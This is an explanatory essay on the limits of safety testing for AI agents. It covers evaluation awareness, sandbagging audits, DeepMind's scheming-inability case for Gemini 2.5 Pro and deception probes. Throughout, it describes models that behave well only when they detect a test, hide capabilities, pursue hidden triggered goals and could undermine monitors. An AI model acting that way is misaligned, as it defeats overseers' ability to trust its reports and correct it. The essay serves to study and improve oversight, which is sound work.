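In the main example, an AI system recommends one of two treatments, A or B, for a disease where recovery also depends on blood pressure. The observers know how patients fare under each treatment. They want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at a particular level. Only 40% of the original patients had that level. All of them recover with A and half recover with B, so A's extra recoveries in this group amount to 20% of all the original patients.

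Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level, so the system might believe that A is better for all of them, or that B is. Its belief about A's overall advantage could therefore lie anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points to 20 + 60 = +80 points. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the observations equally well. Under one, A would help 80% of patients on the second drug and B 20%. Under the other, A would help 40% and B 80%. The observers cannot tell which model the system uses, so they cannot rule out either recommendation.

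In a case like this, the observers can rule out an option only if its rival's observed advantage is larger than the share of cases they have not seen under the new condition. The advantage can't exceed the share they have seen, so they must have seen the new condition in more than half of all cases. For the coding agent, the new condition might be a lack of supervision. If only one test task in ten gave the agent reason to think it was unsupervised, no record of good behaviour could meet this standard.

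Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range, and Bellot and colleagues prove by how much. For instance, testers could choose at random which tasks are unsupervised, so that those tasks don't differ from the others in any other way. This helps only if the agent believes the testers. Another of the theorems shows that when the agent knows something has changed but the observers don't know how, the observers cannot rule out any decision, whatever they have seen.

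Relaxing some of the assumptions widens the bounds only modestly. In the medical example, if the system's beliefs about the patients are only approximately correct, the range might widen to between −55 and +88 points. The assumption about goals matters much more. The system may have learned to pursue a substitute for the intended goal, and without some known connection between the two, its behaviour gives no information about what it will choose elsewhere. A developer trying to find out whether an agent is scheming can't assume that connection, because it is part of what is in doubt. The bounds are therefore useful mainly for agents whose goals the developer has other reasons to trust.

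### Evidence that awareness of a test changes behaviour

Experiments on existing models have found some of the behaviour that the theorems show is possible. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. They taught the models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments unlike those used in training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

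The trained models also showed more awareness that they were being tested. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about evaluation from the models' written reasoning, and fewer when the researchers inserted such remarks. Awareness therefore explains at least part of the low rates. The experiment does not establish how large a part, and 0.4% would be a poor estimate of how often o3 takes covert actions when it sees no sign of a test.

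The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where the rate of deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that it measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the second was smaller, but mentions the model's awareness that it is being tested as one possible factor. Another possible explanation is that these conversations involve a fault that is harder to correct, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so.

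*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar effect in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's tendency to mention evaluation, it became in some cases more likely to misbehave in honeypots, which are situations built to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document from the same year, reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation too often for the results to be reliable.

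However, a model can recognise a test without behaving much differently, and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies in which many models did so. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) compared how often models complied with requests when they thought their answers were being observed and when they didn't. The difference, called the compliance gap, was above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that models' remarks about evaluation had limited effect on their behaviour.

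These results are good evidence against the view that every model puts on good behaviour for its testers. They are less reassuring when the certified error rate is 0.1%, because a gap of 0.9 percentage points would not have counted among the five but could make the rate in use as much as ten times the certified one. All of this research also used English, so *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* compares matched requests in English and five Indian languages.

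### Measuring whether the model noticed

If a developer knew how often the agent recognised its tests, it could calculate the effect of that awareness. If the agent always behaves well in tests it recognises, its violation rate in the other tests could be as high as the certified bound divided by the share of tests it did not recognise, as with trigger situations. For example, if it recognised 99% of the tests, the certified bound of 0.1% would allow a violation rate of up to 10% in the rest.

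Researchers have no dependable way to measure that share. The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer does not show whether the model recognized the test while doing the task. The question itself may prompt the model to look for signs of a test.

The result also depends on how the question is worded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is an open benchmark made from current safety tests and transcripts of real use. It confirmed that leading models can often tell the two apart. It also found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so a tester with the wrong question might conclude that a model can't tell tests from real use when it can.

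Li and colleagues also found that 11.25% of the variance in measurements came from which model had written the transcripts of real use, enough to change the ranking of models. One plausible reason is that models detect another model's writing style. That would make the difference between tests and real use look larger than it is.

Testers can instead search the model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* treats the number of such remarks as only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, since it may recognise one without remarking on it, and outside testers often see only part of the reasoning. If an agent remarks on evaluation in 20% of its tests, it may have recognised anywhere from 20% to all of them, so the count doesn't provide the upper limit that the calculation above needs.

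A third method is to look for the distinction inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained probes to separate test prompts from real ones in six models. In every model, the best probe scored a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen real prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result requires t, the share by which the two sets of prompts differ, to be at least 22%. A model that fully exploited that difference could misbehave 22 percentage points more often in one set than in the other. The probes do not show that any of the six models does this, because a model can contain information it never uses.

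### Whether the argument proves too much

A critic could object that the same reasoning would undermine all learning from experience, because any finite record fits some hypothesis under which the next case will be different. In the philosopher Nelson Goodman's classic example, a stone is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects the unexamined ones to be blue. The conditional model, which follows the rules in tests and breaks them elsewhere, may look just as contrived.

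The objection is partly right. The theorems concern worst cases and do not give the probability that a particular model is a worst case. Srivastava states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. An engineer who rejected every test because it could not rule out the worst case could never approve a bridge.

But people dismiss blue emeralds because they know of no way that examining a stone could change its colour. They take the possibility seriously when a mechanism exists. In 2015 US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. A laboratory could have repeated the standard test a thousand more times without finding the problem. Researchers have shown that many language models can tell tests from real use, and that this awareness changes how some of them behave.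 Developers also keep adjusting a model until it does well on tests, which favours good behaviour during tests whether or not the model behaves the same way in real use.

The disagreement is therefore about a prior probability. Suppose that before the test a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent is not scheming and would pass cleanly, a 5% chance that it is a careless schemer that would break the rules in 1% of test tasks, and a 5% chance that it is a careful schemer that never breaks them in tests. A careless schemer would have less than a one in ten trillion chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a violation, so a clean run all but rules out that possibility. The probability of scheming falls from 10% to 5.3%, and another three million clean tasks would leave it there, because what remains is the probability of a careful schemer, which would pass those tasks too.

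Even if two people agree about every test result, one who began with a one-in-a-million chance of a careful schemer can reasonably stop there, while one who began with 5% cannot. They would come closer to agreeing if they had evidence about the mechanism in this particular agent, such as whether it can tell the company's tests from real work and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

### Tests built from real use

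One way to get such evidence is to give the agent the same tasks with and without an explicit notice that they are tests. If the violation rate changes, the agent's behaviour is not constant. If the rate stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, since the agent may have recognised the tasks as tests even without the notice.

Testers can also try to remove the signs of a test. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues conversations that users began with an earlier one, so both the subjects and the users' style of writing come from real use. This should make t smaller than it is for invented prompts, though it does not make t zero. The conversations contain the earlier model's replies, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a change of author can affect whether a model recognises a test.

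The difficulty is greater for an agent. A continued conversation needs only text, whereas the coding agent needs files, tools and servers that respond to its commands. To test whether the agent would steal the weights, the company must either build an imitation of the server that stores them or expose the real one. An agent that runs commands can also look for signs that it is being tested, such as server logs that go back only to this morning, and any detail the testers forget could be one.

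A realistic test can also fail if a careful schemer knows that companies test their agents and behaves well until it has positive evidence that a situation is real. It would then pass even a test it had not recognised. To get it to misbehave, the testers would need to make it confident that nobody was testing it, which is much harder than leaving it unsure.

A rate certified during assessment also does not by itself extend to later operation that nobody observes, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows. Reviewing a random share of the agent's daily work would narrow this gap, though it would reveal a theft of the weights only after it happened. If people read 300 tasks a day and found no violations for ten days, they would get the same bound of 0.1% for the agent's work in that period. This bound holds even if the tests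 don't resemble real use, provided that the agent cannot tell which tasks people will read.

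## Judging a claim that a dangerous capability is absent

A developer who cannot show how the coding agent would behave unobserved can instead argue that the agent could not copy its weights out of the company's network even if it tried. Balesni and colleagues call this an inability argument. In 2024 they found that developers were relying mainly on such arguments to claim that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

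A claim about capability looks easier to test than one about goals. Testers can ask the agent to steal the weights instead of building a situation in which it would want to. Success is also usually easy to recognise, because testers can check whether the file has reached an outside server. Sometimes the developer doesn't need a test. Balesni and colleagues point out that the architecture and training data of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, are enough to establish that it cannot process audio.

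For most capabilities there is no such shortcut, and the developer has to infer "cannot" from "did not". This inference depends on the premise of full effort, which requires that the agent tried and that the testers gave it the prompts, tools and time it needed to show what it can do. An agent that sandbags fails the first requirement. The second can fail without any deception, for instance if the testers leave out a tool that a thief would supply.

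### No successes in 50 attempts

Suppose the company builds 50 imitations of its network, each laid out differently, and asks the agent to get a dummy weights file out of each one. The agent fails every time. The formula for zero failures also applies to zero successes, and gives a 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on the agent's success rate at tasks of this kind.

An upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate is weak for a dangerous capability. An agent that succeeded at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts, since the chance of failing all of them is only 0.25%. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts down to 5%, the company would need to show that the success rate is at most about 0.05%, which would take roughly 5,800 attempts without a success.

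Real attempts may not be independent. An agent that doesn't understand one part of a network will probably fail at that part every time, so 100 attempts on the same network may provide little more evidence than one. But an agent that keeps notes can learn from its failures. The company might also detect an early attempt and shut the agent down, but that would be evidence that the company's monitoring works, not that the agent lacks the capability.

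If the agent failed on purpose, 5.8% is still a correct bound on how often it succeeds when it has a reason to fail, but not on how often it would succeed if it tried, which could be every time.

### When testers get less than the model can do

The second part of full effort has failed in practice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test, CyberSecEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error in software. Another project, Naptime, then put the same model in new scaffolding, the program around a model that feeds it information and carries out its commands. With it, the model exploited 71% of the errors on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. A certificate based on the original test could have been accurate for GPT-4 Turbo in the old scaffolding, but it would have understated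 the model's single-attempt success rate in the new scaffolding by a factor of 14.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or further training. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the model's limit. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some components of a dangerous skill might learn the others from material it reads while working.

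Their conclusion is too strong if it means that failures are never good evidence. If a skilled team spends a month on a task with the best available tools and still fails, that result is more probable if the model lacks the ability than if it has it. The evidence gets stronger as the team tries harder. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument for misuse, at least in principle. If testers are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities, the testers' failure implies that attackers would fail too. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but lose them if an attacker steals the weights.

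A developer can therefore make an inability claim more defensible by stating whose effort it covers. A strong team of testers can support the claim that "nobody who lacks the weights and has less computing power than our testers could get the agent to do this." That claim doesn't cover scheming, because a scheming model would draw on its own abilities and might be better at doing so than any tester. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot settle the risk from models acting on their own, partly for this reason and partly because there is no way to measure a model's propensities.

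### Detecting sandbagging

The first part of the premise, that the model tried, is hard to check. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is underperformance relative to a model's true capability, which may be unknown. If the model solves 20% of a set of tasks, it may be weak, or it may be able to solve 80% and be holding back.

The UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people can tell these cases apart. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign. A second team had to identify which models sandbagged without knowing how the first team had made them. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' internal activations, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

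In the first phase, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. They were over 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. They recommended deploying only one model, called Cedar in the game, which was a sandbagger.

Several of these mistakes came from expectations about how a model ought to perform. One benign model was made by adding layers to a copy of a small model, which made it larger without changing what it did. The investigators already had the small model and knew it was harmless, but they expected a model of the larger size to perform better and found its failures suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged another benign model partly because its score was almost exactly 50%, supposedly a sign that the model was deliberately controlling its performance.

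Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The investigators looked for prompts that produced surprisingly large gains, reasoning that these would expose hidden ability. But benign models often gained as much as Cedar or more, and some gained from prompts unrelated to the task.

Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tests. But they also responded to harmless habits that the first team had trained into some models, such as overusing double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the result. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), later work found that such probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

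### Fine-tuning as a check

The most effective method in the game was to train a model on one correct solution to a test task and then run the test again. After this training, Cedar's scores rose above the level they reached when the researchers unlocked its abilities. The investigators recognised Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one of the benign models. But they became less sure about the second sandbagger, which they had caught in the first phase, and finished with two correct classifications out of five. They had run out of time to train the second sandbagger on the one kind of task where it held back. When the researchers ran that training after the game, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

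A rise in score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One benign model gained 10 points on a difficult science test. The second sandbagger gained 35 points but had been hiding only 13, so part of its gain must have been ordinary improvement. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training gave the best result. Picking the highest of several noisy scores raises any model's result a little, which may explain some of the benign models' gains.

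This ambiguity matters less for an inability claim, because the company wants to know what its agent can do and can use the higher score whether the agent had been holding back or had learned from the example. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends training a model before a test to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it. The company could train a copy of its agent on one successful extraction of the dummy file and then test it on the 50 imitation networks. If the copy still failed every time, the bound of 5.8% would be much more convincing.

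The training has to match the task. Training the second sandbagger on other kinds of tasks did not reveal the one ability it was hiding, and training models to stop refusing harmful requests revealed no hidden ability in either sandbagger. Someone also has to produce the correct solution, and as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can do that for an attack that no human has yet discovered. The company could instead reward the agent for succeeding, if it can recognise success, but an agent that failed consistently enough would never receive a reward to learn from.

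The check also requires permission to train the model, which many outside testers don't have. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) treats it as established that fine-tuning brings out hidden capability for anyone who has the weights. The evidence for this comes largely from models that researchers had trained to underperform, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that these may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back for reasons of its own. Such a model might do well whenever it detected that it was being trained and still hold back elsewhere. The game also had only two sandbaggers in its final round. Even if they were typical of all sandbaggers, two successes out of two would leave a 95% upper bound of 78% on the share that the check would miss.

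### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme harmfully

These difficulties affect a real safety case, Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues make the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), and its outline is below.

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm in the intended deployment only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
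2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, because it does worse than humans on tasks that reflect the stealth real scheming would require.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness, because it fails tasks that a model with basic situational awareness would pass.
4. Therefore it could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The argument needs only one of steps 2 and 3 to be true. Step 1 rests partly on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do so.

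The evidence for steps 2 and 3 came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests included hiding the traces of an action, getting past a monitor and influencing a person's decision. Most of the awareness tests required the model to notice that something in its own setup was preventing it from finishing a task, and to change that part of the setup.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives results for a preview version of the model. On eight of the eleven awareness challenges, the model never succeeded in 50 trials of each. As in the example of the imitation networks, this gives an upper bound on its success rate of 5.8% for each challenge, or 9.7% if all eight bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence. The trials repeated particular challenges, so the bounds don't extend to others. The model did best on a challenge to give itself access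 to more tools, succeeding in 42% of trials. It had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests.

The 42% shows that the model had some of the ability, so the argument depends on where DeepMind set the threshold for "sufficient". DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". It also warned that its human baselines, which step 2 relies on, "should be taken with a pinch of salt" because they were few and noisy.

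### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports an assessment that took six reviewers about four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft. The reviewers searched for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, and developed the most promising ones into three counter-cases. They wanted to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, which is a more modest aim than showing that the model is dangerous.

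The first counter-case concerns the tests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests, hiding traces and getting past a monitor, gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. Two others gave weak evidence against it. In one of these, models changed a person's decision 35% to 56% of the time without the person noticing. The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had no argument against sandbagging. A model with some awareness of its situation would have the means and a motive to do badly on a test of that awareness, so they thought the case assumed what it was supposed to prove.

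The second counter-case is against comparing AI systems with employees. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. People who check a model's work may also come to trust it too much. If a model helps write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI systems, it could attack that oversight.

According to the third counter-case, no test results could be enough without assurance about the organisation that produced them. For example, developers update their models continually, and results for one version don't automatically apply to the next. The test equipment is also software that an internally deployed model might be able to alter. The reviewers wanted evidence that someone controls these changes and has the authority to stop a deployment.

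Two reviewers then judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. They made the comparison used in a likelihood ratio but answered in words, because they considered any numbers too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
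| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The support is moderate for claims about how the model did on these tasks and weak for claims about the abilities that matter in deployment. The tests covered only a few of the ways in which a model could be stealthy or aware of its situation. A low score may also have causes other than a lack of the ability being tested. A model that fails a long task requiring stealth may just be bad at planning, and one that leaves a configuration file alone may be aware of its situation but not act on that awareness.

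The remaining reason is that the tests may not have given the model all the equipment that full effort requires. DeepMind tested the model mostly by itself and in single sessions, whereas a deployed agent may have better tools, a memory and instructions that describe its surroundings. An agent that keeps notes for a month could learn things about its deployment that no single session would reveal. The system around it might also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, so the model would need less stealth.

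The reviewers emphasize sandbagging in their first counter-case but don't mention it when explaining these ratings. So even if DeepMind had proved that Gemini 2.5 Pro tried its hardest on every task, the support for the broader claims would probably still have been weak. A developer who responded to the review only by adding a check for sandbagging would leave most of the problem unsolved.

The reviewers' judgement has limits. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the optimism of a safety case's authors. Another pair of reviewers might have drawn the line between moderate and weak support differently. The original pair also held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research. They praised the argument as unusually explicit and said that its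 gaps reflected the state of the field.

DeepMind had anticipated many of the reviewers' objections. It acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific, and that the stealth tests might not generalise to sabotage of code or research. It listed sandbagging, evaluation awareness and later improvements in scaffolding as reasons a failed test might understate what the model can do. It also recognised that a model might escape oversight through speed or superhuman programming skill, and that companies might have economic reasons to oversee AI systems less closely than people. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, and extended it to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers complained that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

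### How far the argument extends to newer models

An inability argument tends to expire, because developers are working to make their models more capable. The reviewers point out that planning and situational awareness make an agent more useful, so DeepMind was trying to build some of the abilities that its argument required its models to lack. Inability claims about cyber capability can also become outdated quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra reliably broke into the simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into.

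Google was still using the argument about stealth and awareness in November 2025, when its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the newer model solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and had not reached the level of concern. The report calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and does not tie these results to an explicit rule for accepting risk. It is hard to say how much the model improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because one report gives the number of challenges solved and the other gives success rates over repeated trials.

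The same report shows how much a score of zero depends on the difficulty of the test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tasks, but none of 13 in a newer set. If the 13 were a random sample of such challenges, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate would be about 21%. Despite the zero, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had passed the threshold for an early warning, though not the critical level itself, and kept its safeguards in place.

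By April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) had introduced a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Below that level, Google accepts the risk from misalignment because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Before an external or high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached the level, Google must show either that its safeguards reduce the risk enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The second option is a claim about the model's disposition, which developers could avoid making while they could argue that the model was incapable.

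*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* already provides some evidence about those propensities. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the program running the scenarios was set to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, which usually made them act more safely, so the rates could be higher in situations they took to be real.

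## Adding evidence from inside the model and from its training

A developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to scheme has to claim that the model is unlikely to scheme. An error-rate certificate can support this claim somewhat. In the earlier example, a clean run of 3,000 tasks lowered the probability of scheming from 10% to 5.3%, and three million more left it there. The formula behind those figures shows which other kinds of evidence could lower it further.

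### How far a clean record lowers the probability

Call a model disposed if it has the dangerous disposition. Suppose that a share c of disposed models would pass every test of the kind the testers run, and that the rest break the rules in a share r of test tasks. The chance that a disposed model passes n tests is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − r)^n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chance levels off at c. With c = 0.5 and r = 1%, the chance is 68% after 100 tests, 52% after 300 and 50% after 3,000. If models without the disposition always pass, a developer starting with a 10% probability that the model has the disposition should lower it to 7.1%, 5.5% and 5.3% after clean runs of those lengths. The table shows where the probability stops falling for other starting probabilities.

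| Share of disposed models that pass every test (c) | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The prior and c are both judgements rather than measurements, because nobody has a collection of naturally occurring schemers from which to count how many there are or how many pass. The value of c also depends on the premises of scoring, reach and constancy, because a model with the disposition can pass every test if any one of them fails. Two developers with the same certificate could reasonably put c at 0.1 and 0.9, and their conclusions would differ by a factor of eight.

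### How much confidence has to come first

Engineers who assess safety-critical software also start from priors that they cannot measure. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state a few beliefs instead of a full prior, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the most pessimistic result. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such results for the probability that software will run without failure in future, assuming that failures follow a Bernoulli process, in which each run fails independently with the same probability.

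In a simple version, the assessor states only the probability θ that the software has no faults at all. The remaining 1 − θ could sit on any failure rate p. After n clean runs, the chance of at least one failure in the next m runs is

(1 − θ)(1 − p)^n · (1 − (1 − p)^m) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n),

and the assessor reports the highest value this takes for any p. A large p would probably have shown up in the tests and a tiny one would rarely cause trouble later, so the worst case lies in between.

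With θ = 90% and 3,000 clean runs, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next 3,000 is 2.6%. Over the next million it is 9.8%, so the tests barely reduce the original 10% doubt. An assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next 3,000 runs will be clean must be about 96% sure beforehand that the software is faultless. To be 99% sure about the next million runs, the assessor must be about 99% sure beforehand.

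Even this worst case assumes the failure rate is the same in tests and in use. If a model might recognise tests, an equally conservative assessor would have to set c to 1, and the probability of scheming would stay at 10% after any number of clean tests. Anyone who uses a lower c needs to justify it.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that runs are independent. With weak evidence and some conservative priors, additional failure-free runs eventually make the assessor less confident in the software. This could be because a very long record without failures is also what one would expect if each run tended to repeat the outcome of the last.

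A long clean record for the coding agent could have a similar effect for a different reason. Suppose an agent without the disposition still breaks a rule by accident once in 10,000 tasks, while a careful schemer never does. After 3,000 clean tasks the probability of scheming is 7.0%, and after 30,000 it is 53%, because most honest agents would have made a mistake by then. If careful schemers broke rules by accident at the same rate, the probability would be 5.3% in both cases. Before treating a perfect record as the best possible result, a developer therefore needs to estimate how many mistakes an honest agent would make.

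### What a detector could add

Developers can check for hidden capabilities by training the model on correct solutions and seeing whether its score rises. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, points out that it is unclear whether any similar check exists for tests of a model's goals, and proposes reading the model's internal activations instead. A model that deceives strategically probably has to keep track of the truth it is concealing, so a detector might find that truth in the activations even if the model's answers never reveal it.

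Suppose the company has a detector that raises an alarm for 95% of models with the disposition and 1% of those without it. A clean reading is then about a twentieth as likely from a model with the disposition as from one without it (5% against 99%). A clean reading would lower the probability of scheming from 5.3% to 0.28%, which is lower than any number of further tests could bring it. An alarm would raise it from 5.3% to 84%.

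The detector's 95% detection rate has to hold for disposed models that have already passed the tests, since the tests have removed the rest. The traits that let a schemer pass may also make it harder to detect from its internals. If the detector catches only 50% of these models, a clean reading lowers the probability that the model is disposed from 5.3% to about 2.7%.

A detector's catch rate is an error rate that researchers measure on examples they have made, so the argument again needs the linking premises. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of planted cases, researchers would need to test 59 independent cases with no misses. If they tested only eight and the detector caught them all, it could still miss up to 31% at the same confidence level. Both bounds apply only to cases from the same source as the planted ones, so a developer must still assume that a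 schemer that arose by itself would give similar readings.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers currently have no way to test whether a detector works on strategic deception. It accepts that a detector trained on simpler lies might work. But a developer would need evidence that it does before pausing a deployment because of an alarm or relying on the absence of one.

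### Probes for lies and hidden goals

Most of these detectors are probes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Researchers now use a technique from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), in which they ask the model a follow-up question about what it has just done and probe its activations as it answers.

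Researchers usually rate a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general-purpose probe improved AUC by 3.2 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight improved it by 10.8. In a real assessment, the developer would have to know in advance what type of deception to expect, which is the reach premise again.

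A probe can also pick up something other than deception. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutral examples learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding examples in just four writing styles to the training data made the probes work on styles that were not in that data. Some of the probes detected that the model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not it then did. A model that schemes for its own goals has no such instructions, so these probes might not detect it.

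In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to overcome such problems with more data and more flexible probes. They aim to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, so a misleading answer that is literally true does not count. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts in which the text itself or common knowledge shows whether the final answer is false. To take a reading, they ask a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and subtract one score from the other.

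They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. Across 14 scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms. At that threshold, on the largest Qwen model, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did.

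Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to testing for a hidden disposition. They used eight versions of one Qwen model, each trained to pursue a secret goal, such as making up citations on AI safety, and to deny it when asked. The probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its own goal from its true denial of a goal it didn't have. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the text didn't reveal which denials were false.

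The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, and 81% and 83% for two others. It was only 63% for the last, which had been trained to sandbag in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues give evidence that this model may not have believed, when asked, that it had the goal. When they showed it an example of the sandbagging, the AUC rose to 93%. If they are right, the probe correctly detected what the model believed, but a developer using it would still have had no warning of the sandbagging.

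A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying the lie, did about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8%. It still requires access to the model's word probabilities, which an outside tester may not have.

One of the eight models had a goal that depended on its circumstances. If its instructions described the user as an enterprise customer, it steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the goal was active, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% when the goal was dormant, the same as the false-alarm rate.

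With the first pair of figures, a clean reading would lower a 5.3% probability to 0.34%, while with the second it would leave the probability unchanged. The dormant scores had an AUC of 75%, so they did contain some information, but not at that threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. A probe detects only what is active in the present circumstances, so the company may have to create the trigger situation before it probes its agent.

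A probe with a high AUC can also have a low catch rate at the thresholds a company could use in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification with an AUC of 97.9%. The probe detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. False alarms add up because each run has many turns. If they were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would set off at least one alarm about a third of the time at the 2% setting.

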